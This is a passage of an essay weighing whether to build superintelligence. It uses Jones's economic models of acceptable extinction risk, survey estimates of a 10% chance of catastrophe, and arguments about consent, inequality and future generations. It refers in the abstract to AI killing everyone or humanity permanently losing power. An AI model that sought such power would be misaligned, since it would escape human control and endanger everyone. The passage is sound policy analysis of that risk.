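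Sceptics tend to reject the question or call the danger remote. The philosopher Nicholas Agar called the danger remote in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016). He accepted that nobody yet knew how to make a superintelligence safe, but thought people could reasonably expect to find out, as with many unsolved problems. He concluded that fear of very improbable disasters should not delay the benefits people can expect from AI.

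If a disaster is very improbable, Jones's figures support Agar. A one-in-a-thousand risk is below every limit in the tables for Jones's second model. But most of the researchers surveyed do not consider a disaster that improbable. Agar's optimism about finding a solution can also support waiting, because if researchers will probably solve the problem within ten years, launching before then takes a risk that people could have avoided.

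When *γ* is 2 or 3, the median of 10% falls between Jones's limits, too high a risk to take for wealth alone but low enough to take for a doubled lifespan. On these numbers, the case for building superintelligence depends much more on medicine than on economic growth, so it matters a great deal whether narrower AI could deliver the same treatments.

### Whether the probabilities can bear the weight

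The survey's 10% covers a different risk from Jones's limits. It includes a permanent loss of human power as well as extinction, and it is an estimate for future AI in general, whereas Jones's limits apply to the risk of adopting a particular system. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone will build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that it kills everyone if they do, will put the overall risk at 10%, but the figure to compare with Jones's limit is the 20%.

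The same figure can also spread without new evidence. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models a question from a researchers' survey, and they gave the 10% figure. Kauk warns that these answers probably echo the models' training data, including published polls of experts. People who have read those polls may also be repeating them.

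Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised a deeper objection when she told Scripps News that somebody has to be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. She is right that no experiment can confirm a 10% chance of an event that has never happened. But people still have to decide whether to build superintelligence, and anyone who goes ahead is treating the risk as low enough, whether or not they name a figure. Her objection is a stronger reason to distrust precise figures than to avoid judging the risk at all.

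People can choose between launching superintelligence now and never launching it even if they are uncertain about the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 38% can treat it as 20%, which is within Jones's 29% limit. But if tests could reveal which figure is right, they should run the tests first, because they would launch at 2% and refuse at 38%. Conclusions that depend on small differences in risk are unreliable. In Jones's results with logarithmic utility, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the best plan from forty years of AI to none, and informed people disagree about the risk by far more than that.

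### A gamble imposed on everyone

Jones's planner adds up everybody's expected wellbeing, which hides large differences between people. With *γ* = 2 and a yearly extinction risk of 2%, the average American should refuse to run the AI at all. Somebody with half that consumption and the same attitude to risk should want it to run for more than five years, at a total risk of about 10%, because extra money does more for a poorer person. The planner cannot satisfy both, and averaging their preferences does not give it the consent that Häggström asks for.

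The highest acceptable risk also depends on how widely the wealth is shared. The 14% limit is based on everybody becoming infinitely rich. If only one person in a hundred does, and the other ninety-nine face the same chance of death but gain nothing, average utility rises only from 6 to 6.01 and the limit falls to less than 0.2%.

Jones's model, like Bostrom's, also assumes that a certainty of 10% of people dying is equivalent to a 10% chance of everyone dying. But if 10% of people died, the survivors could bring up the children of the dead and carry on what they were doing, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do so. Jones notes that many people feel the two risks are not equivalent, and that accounting for this would lower his limits on acceptable risk.

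### When future people count

Caring more about future generations can raise or lower Jones's limits. If AI brings infinite wealth but does not lengthen lives, reducing the discount rate lowers the acceptable risk, from 7% to 3% when *γ* is 2, because extinction would destroy a future that counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

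The 91% figure assumes that births continue at the same rate, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. The planner values every additional person. In another example from Jones, the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, so the population doubles only once. A planner who gives equal weight to all generations should then accept a risk of up to 50%. If the world can support only a fixed number of people, longer lives mean fewer births and the total amount of life stays the same, so the same planner would accept no risk for longevity alone.

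Even the 50% limit applies only when the alternative is never launching. Suppose humanity could last a million years and could make the launch completely safe by waiting a century. Waiting would lose the extra population for 100 of those million years. By the same arithmetic, launching now would be worthwhile only if the risk were below 1 in 20,000. Giving future people full weight therefore favours caution here, as it did in *Astronomical Waste*.
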